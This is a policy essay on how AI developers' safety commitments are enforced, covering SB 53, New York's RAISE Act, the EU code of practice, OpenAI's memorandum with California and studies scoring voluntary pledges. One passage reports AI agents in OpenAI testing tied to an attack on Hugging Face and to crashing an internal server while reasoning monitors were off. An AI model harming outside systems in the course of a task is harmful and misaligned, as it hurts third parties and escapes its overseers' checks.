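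SB 53 may cover OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI has designated a different document as its framework under the law. The statute defines a "frontier AI framework" as documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. That describes the Preparedness Framework quite well, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI has two such frameworks and must follow both. OpenAI would answer that the statute requires one framework and that it has specified which one.

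Even if OpenAI won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still cover anything it says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. OpenAI could face a penalty for telling the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework when it does not. But if SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies only to the newer document, OpenAI could drop a commitment from the Preparedness Framework without breaching that duty.

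### Whether companies promise less when the promise is enforceable

A company's lawyers have reason to keep the enforceable document short and cautious. Every extra commitment creates another possible violation, and SB 53 does not penalize a company for leaving one out. The Midas Project made a related complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Steven Adler had said that companies should not grade their own homework, and the group added that companies also write the grading standards.

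OpenAI's newer framework shows signs of this caution. The company's legal department oversees the process for updating it. OpenAI promises to publish important changes within 30 days, which is exactly what the statute requires. The newer framework also changes working with outsiders from something OpenAI does to something it "may" do.

It is harder to show that SB 53 reduced what companies promise overall. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published the new document. Google and OpenAI had already weakened their commitments in early 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause, but neither its stated reasons nor Karnofsky's involved penalties.

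The evidence better supports the conclusion that SB 53 has led companies to separate a legal minimum from the rest of their promises. That is still an improvement for companies that used to publish little. The Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks common practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. But ambitious promises stay in a document that the company can abandon more easily. A statute could avoid much of this problem by setting the minimum itself.

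### New York, auditors and the November proposals

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days SB 53 usually allows. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect early in 2027. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

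Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, only state-registered auditors may audit compliance with California's AI laws from 2029. They must not check their own earlier work, and their reports must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Such a report could give the attorney general much better evidence of whether a company broke its own safety framework than the company's summary would.

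The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. A company may pay one for an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This partly answers Londono's question about whether a good audit protects a company. In California, it may help the company's defence but doesn't guarantee a win.

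Newsom ordered state officials to publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027 and to open the register that year. An auditor hired under the White House accord by 31 December 2026 therefore can't yet have California's designation.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission and instructed the state to develop minimum standards. Amendments of 24 August removed both provisions, a change the software trade group BSA welcomed. Less than three months later, on 18 November, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended that the state set such standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also proposed compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

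Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the panel suggested the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The panel also recommended shortening the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 48 hours.

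As Wiblin pointed out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, none of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to follow through. If they adopt the baseline, a company could still write a cautious framework, but it would also have to meet the state's standards.

### The European code of practice

The EU already has duties that do not depend on a company's own framework. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models have four further duties:

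- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the most capable models
- to track and report serious incidents
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

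These duties are general, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a company should write a framework, define risk levels, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report its assessments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act and has a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

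Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies have what Hohfeld called a liberty to refuse the code, but they still have duties under the AI Act, including a duty to address systemic risk. A company that refuses has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those duties, and it can expect more requests for information.

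The main difference between SB 53 and the EU rules is how far a company's own wording can limit its duties. If a company writes "we may consult outside experts" in its California framework, it has probably reduced what California can hold it to. Writing the same words for the EU does not reduce its statutory duty to assess and mitigate risks, and the AI Office can still conclude that its methods are inadequate. OpenAI's newer framework serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU code, so its vague passages may cause OpenAI more trouble in the EU than in California. For example, the framework has no tiers for manipulation, but the code specifically requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

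Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models if it intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, fails to supply information or supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores an order to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

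Fines are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that departs from the code has not automatically committed an offence, but it has lost the easiest way to prove that it complied with the Act.

### What a breach could cost OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or roughly $5.7 million an hour. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue. It first counts one violation for each of the three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint, then uses a stricter count of nine, one for each of three risks per release.

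| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $50 billion | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, three violations | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| SB 53, nine violations | $9 million | 0.018% | About 95 minutes |
| New York's law, three violations | $7 million | 0.014% | About 74 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

New York's law does not apply to those releases, and its row shows only the scale of the penalties. California would need to prove 1,500 violations of SB 53 to reach the EU figure, though the statute doesn't define how to count them.

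The EU figure is also too high for a fine decided in 2026, because the Act bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, which would make the maximum about $390 million. That is still about 130 times the maximum for three violations of SB 53, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the breach.

Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the consequences of breaking the law, would regard California's $3 million penalty as a small fee. If delaying a model by a day cost OpenAI even a fortieth of its daily revenue, the delay would cost more than the penalty. But a court judgment that OpenAI broke its own framework could cost it much more. Injured people could use the judgment as evidence of carelessness, business customers might demand stronger contracts, and investors would ask what else the company had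 ignored. These effects give SB 53 some force, though much less against a company that has decided it doesn't need to be trusted.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

The third route began as a negotiation. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. On 27 October the two sides signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object and OpenAI agreed to a list of conditions. Six clauses matter most here:

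- *Clause 4.* The for-profit company will publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission.
- *Clause 8.* On safety and security, the company's board must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- *Clause 9.* The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
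- *Clause 11.* That committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- *Clause 24.* The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes.
- *Clause 27.* The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

People often call a non-binding agreement a "memorandum of understanding." The last two clauses strongly suggest that this one is binding, since the parties would have little reason to choose a court for an agreement that no court could enforce. Bonta also gave OpenAI something in return by agreeing not to object.

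OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, but clause 27 prevents it from releasing itself from the memorandum. This gives the attorney general an immunity that readers of a safety framework lack. The attorney general can still release OpenAI without asking the public. People who benefit from the agreement probably can't enforce it, for the same reason that the residents in *Martinez* could not enforce the job-training contracts.

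The safety clauses differ in what they require. Clause 11 gives the committee the power to halt a release but no duty to use it, so a committee that approved every model might never breach the clause. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

Clause 8 imposes a duty concerning directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely prove. The duty applies to the board, so an engineer's decision to resume a risky test to save time would not by itself show that the directors considered the shareholders' profits.

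Clause 4 clearly requires OpenAI to publish the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It may not require OpenAI to keep that promise. The words "the principles the PBC will use" suggest that it does, but a court might read them as only a description of the Charter.

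The memorandum sets no fine. To enforce it, the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order, and OpenAI could dispute what each clause means. He also has leverage because he relied on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object to the restructuring, and he reserved his rights. If an important statement turned out to be false, he could try to reopen the question, which would worry OpenAI much more than a $1 million penalty.

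### The first review of the agreement

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the memorandum, most of which Delaware's attorney general had also obtained. The campaign had considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, so it had no reason to be generous. Its ratings came out as follows:

| Rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
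| Compliant | 5 | Publishing the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual right of approval; regular meetings with the attorney general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Policies on conflicts of interest |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
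| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; the first annual report |

The reviewers did not rate any commitment as definitely broken. They based their doubts about clause 8 mainly on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

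These facts are good evidence of poor oversight, but weaker evidence of a breach of clause 8. The reviewers acknowledge that the company's certificate of incorporation contains the required provision. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors discussed the tests or what they considered. The complaint about resources is easier to investigate. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit is made up of part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs, so the attorney general could ask how many people work for the committee.

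He should also be able to read the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, because clause 9 requires OpenAI to send it to him promptly. The public can't read it, so the reviewers could only presume that OpenAI had complied.

The best public evidence about the committee comes from Musk's lawsuit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. The power in clause 11 has therefore had some practical effect, although the reviewers reported no testimony about when or why the committee used it.

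## Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce?

California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's agreement with the state. Most voluntary commitments have no such enforcer, so whether companies keep them depends on other pressures. Several groups have tried to measure how often companies keep these commitments.

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept their promises. It splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text of the commitments. For example, the commitment to "red-team" models (attack them to find their weaknesses) became three indicators: whether the company does this with its own staff, whether it also uses outsiders, and whether the tests cover every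 risk the text lists.

The researchers scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

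| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The paper reports two average scores for protecting weights because Palantir's score is 0% in the text and 100% in the table. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero.

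The top score is inflated because companies that don't make audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The study's main limit is that it measures only public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, the same as a company that left them unprotected. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security measures in detail. The low score for weights therefore doesn't show that most companies broke their promise to protect them.

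Public reporting is different, because a company that promises to publish something and doesn't has normally broken its promise. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations of their main model: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But some of the others could reply that their models fell below the level of capability at which the commitment applied.

The scores can also be too generous. "Protecting children" is so vague that Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step. Meta got one for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse material harder to detect. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and the researchers suspected that the early signers' existing business practices were a better fit for the pledge.

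They recommended that future commitments define success exactly and suit each company's role, since some signers barely develop models. They also wanted companies to let the public check their compliance, for instance by publishing a report six months after signing. This last recommendation would help most with companies' silence.

### The deadline set at Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a framework exists.

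Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 signers had not fully met the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites The Midas Project's tracker and reports that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

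Some of the others published later. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, bringing the total to 20 signers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among them, ten from the original 16 signers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework.

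The original signers have a mediocre record, given that a company can keep this promise by writing a document. Fewer than half kept the whole promise on time, and just under two-thirds had published a framework by the end of the year.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can also meet the deadline with a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 51%, so stronger promises are possible. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati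 company that came third.

These scores measure how much companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues warned that the scores might overrate a company with a detailed framework and poor follow-through, and gave xAI as an example. xAI had committed to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. The timing raises the suspicion that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results, though it may have had other reasons.

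The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Alibaba and Z.ai a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Of the eight companies in the previous edition, four had lower grades this time and only Meta had a higher one. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at dangerous thresholds.

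The Index grades safety in general, so an F does not mean that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and had no framework to break. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies on evidence that companies mostly control, and it has to assume that their official reports are true.

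### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, on 25 March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a safety report with it, in apparent breach of its 2023 promise to report on major new models. Google published a first report later that month. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

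In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, argued that Google's late reporting violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks. It also accused Google of explicitly breaking another promise by not saying whether governments had helped test the model, even when reporters asked.

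Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the Institute received the model only after the release.

The complaint about lateness is weaker than it seems, because the 2023 text set no deadline for reports and Google published its main results within five weeks. A report published after millions of people have started using a model is much less useful, but Google had not promised to publish on the day of release. The Seoul text also did not require companies to let a government test each model before release.

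The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The signers had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved, "if at all". Google could have kept this promise by writing that no government had tested the model before release. It provided the information only after about five months and a letter from 60 parliamentarians, who had no power to penalize it.

### Pressure from outside the courts

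Public criticism of this kind works only if a company has something to lose. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but they mostly reward what they can see. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which helps sell them, while only five reported safety evaluations. A business customer with its own security team can ask harder questions than an individual subscriber.

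*Staff* know much more than outsiders do about what happens inside a company, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Google's employees won the weapons pledge in 2018 but couldn't stop the company from dropping it seven years later. Staff also need to be able to speak out. In mid-2026, only two of the nine companies in the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, and the experts criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it.

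Investors dislike scandals and lawsuits, but they may also welcome the end of an expensive promise. The statement against Anthropic just before its share sale was an attempt to use that dislike, but it had to compete with investors' interest in saving money.

*Rivals* have the expertise to notice a breach and may gain customers by exposing it. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had an average score of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Peer pressure could explain some of that gap, but the members are also among the richest AI companies and can afford to publish more. Rivals can also weaken a promise, since a company may relax its safeguards when others have done so.

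The threat of legislation probably has the clearest effect. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A company may keep a voluntary promise partly to persuade lawmakers that they don't need to legislate, but that motive disappears if the company becomes confident that lawmakers won't legislate anyway.

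### When keeping a promise pays

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a company cares only about money, like Holmes's bad man. It keeps a promise if

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach, and *L* is what the company loses if they do. The loss includes customers, staff and any fine.

Imagine a company that has promised to let outsiders test each model before release. The tests and the delay cost $20 million. If the company skips them, there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out, and the scandal would then cost $100 million. The expected loss is only $10 million, so the company skips the tests. These invented figures show what would change its mind:

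| Change | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| It must publish a report of each test | 30% | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| An independent auditor checks | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| A fine of $1 million | 10% | $101 million | $10.1 million | No |
| A fine of $390 million | 10% | $490 million | $49 million | Yes |

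The smaller fine is the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, and the larger is roughly the most that OpenAI could have faced under the EU AI Act, based on its 2025 revenue. A small fine makes almost no difference by itself. Publication and audits work without any fine, but only because a scandal would already do the company serious harm. If customers and staff didn't care, and *L* was therefore close to zero, then without a fine the company would skip the tests even if an auditor could find every breach.

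If a company promised to pause development and pausing would cost it $1 billion, none of the scenarios in the table would give it enough financial reason to keep the promise. Even with certain detection and the larger fine, breaking the promise would cost it less than $500 million. This may help explain why the leading companies have published frameworks but weakened their promises to pause.

A company can also openly weaken its promise. Suppose the bad publicity from doing so would cost it $15 million. If it doesn't have to publish reports, the company would rather break the original promise in secret, at an expected cost of $10 million. If it does have to publish them, a breach costs $30 million and compliance costs $20 million, so weakening the promise is the cheapest choice. The reporting requirement then makes the company more honest but no safer. Preventing this would require some limit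 on revising promises, such as a long notice period.

The model leaves out conscience. Many people at AI companies care about safety, and they may keep a promise even when it costs the company more than it saves. But the people who depend on the promise can't easily tell how long the company will keep it if competition gets harder.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira used game theory to model a race between AI developers in which the first to finish wins a large prize. At each step, a developer can work safely, which costs more and takes longer, or unsafely, which risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy those who do better.

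The result depends on how likely a disaster is. If a disaster is very likely, developers choose safety on their own. If it is very unlikely, the group does better by taking the risk. In between, all developers would gain if everyone were careful, but careless developers win the race and others copy them.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle case, but it slows down useful innovation when the risk is low. The paper therefore tests a voluntary agreement to work safely, in which only developers who join and then break it are punished. In a short race, this produced good results at every level of risk, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

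This finding supports pledges with penalties, so it doesn't support the White House accord as it stands. It also depends on someone noticing breaches and on the punishment slowing the offender down. More importantly for the public, the model measures outcomes by how well the developers do. If a disaster mostly hurts other people, the level of risk that is best for the developers could be far too high for everyone else, and letting developers opt out would be much harder to defend.

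Later work changed some of these assumptions. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, found that the conflict shrinks when a few developers have far more influence than the rest, which reduces the need for regulation, and that regulators could get good results by concentrating on a small minority of developers. Uneven influence seems closer to the real industry. Alalawi and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, included users and regulators in their model and found that regulators also need a reason to do their job well. That reason could come from government rewards or from users who trust AI only when its regulators are effective.

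### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tested voluntary promises for much longer. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American trade association for chemical companies started Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and avoiding accidents. At first, the programme had no outside audits or real penalties.

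In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results using emissions data from about 1,500 chemical companies up to 1996. Since 1987, a federal law had required American factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox compared each factory's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join, and once the programme had begun, members improved more slowly than non-members.

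Members may have differed from non-members in ways that had nothing to do with the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which covered 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. Membership may have improved companies' reputations, making it safer for them to do less about pollution.

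But in a study of 2,963 plants, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every hundred plants. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and is impossible to hide, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. In the model, preventing accidents partly pays for itself, and *p* is close to 100%.

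If AI companies behave similarly, they should be more reliable about keeping promises that also protect themselves. Protecting model weights is one such promise, since a thief would take the company's most valuable asset. That is another reason to suspect that the very low score for weight protection in the White House study partly reflects secrecy. Outside checks matter more for promises to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because that testing mainly protects other people.

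From 2005, the chemical association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. The association took more than 15 years to add that check, and researchers could see the need for it only because a law had made every factory publish its emissions.
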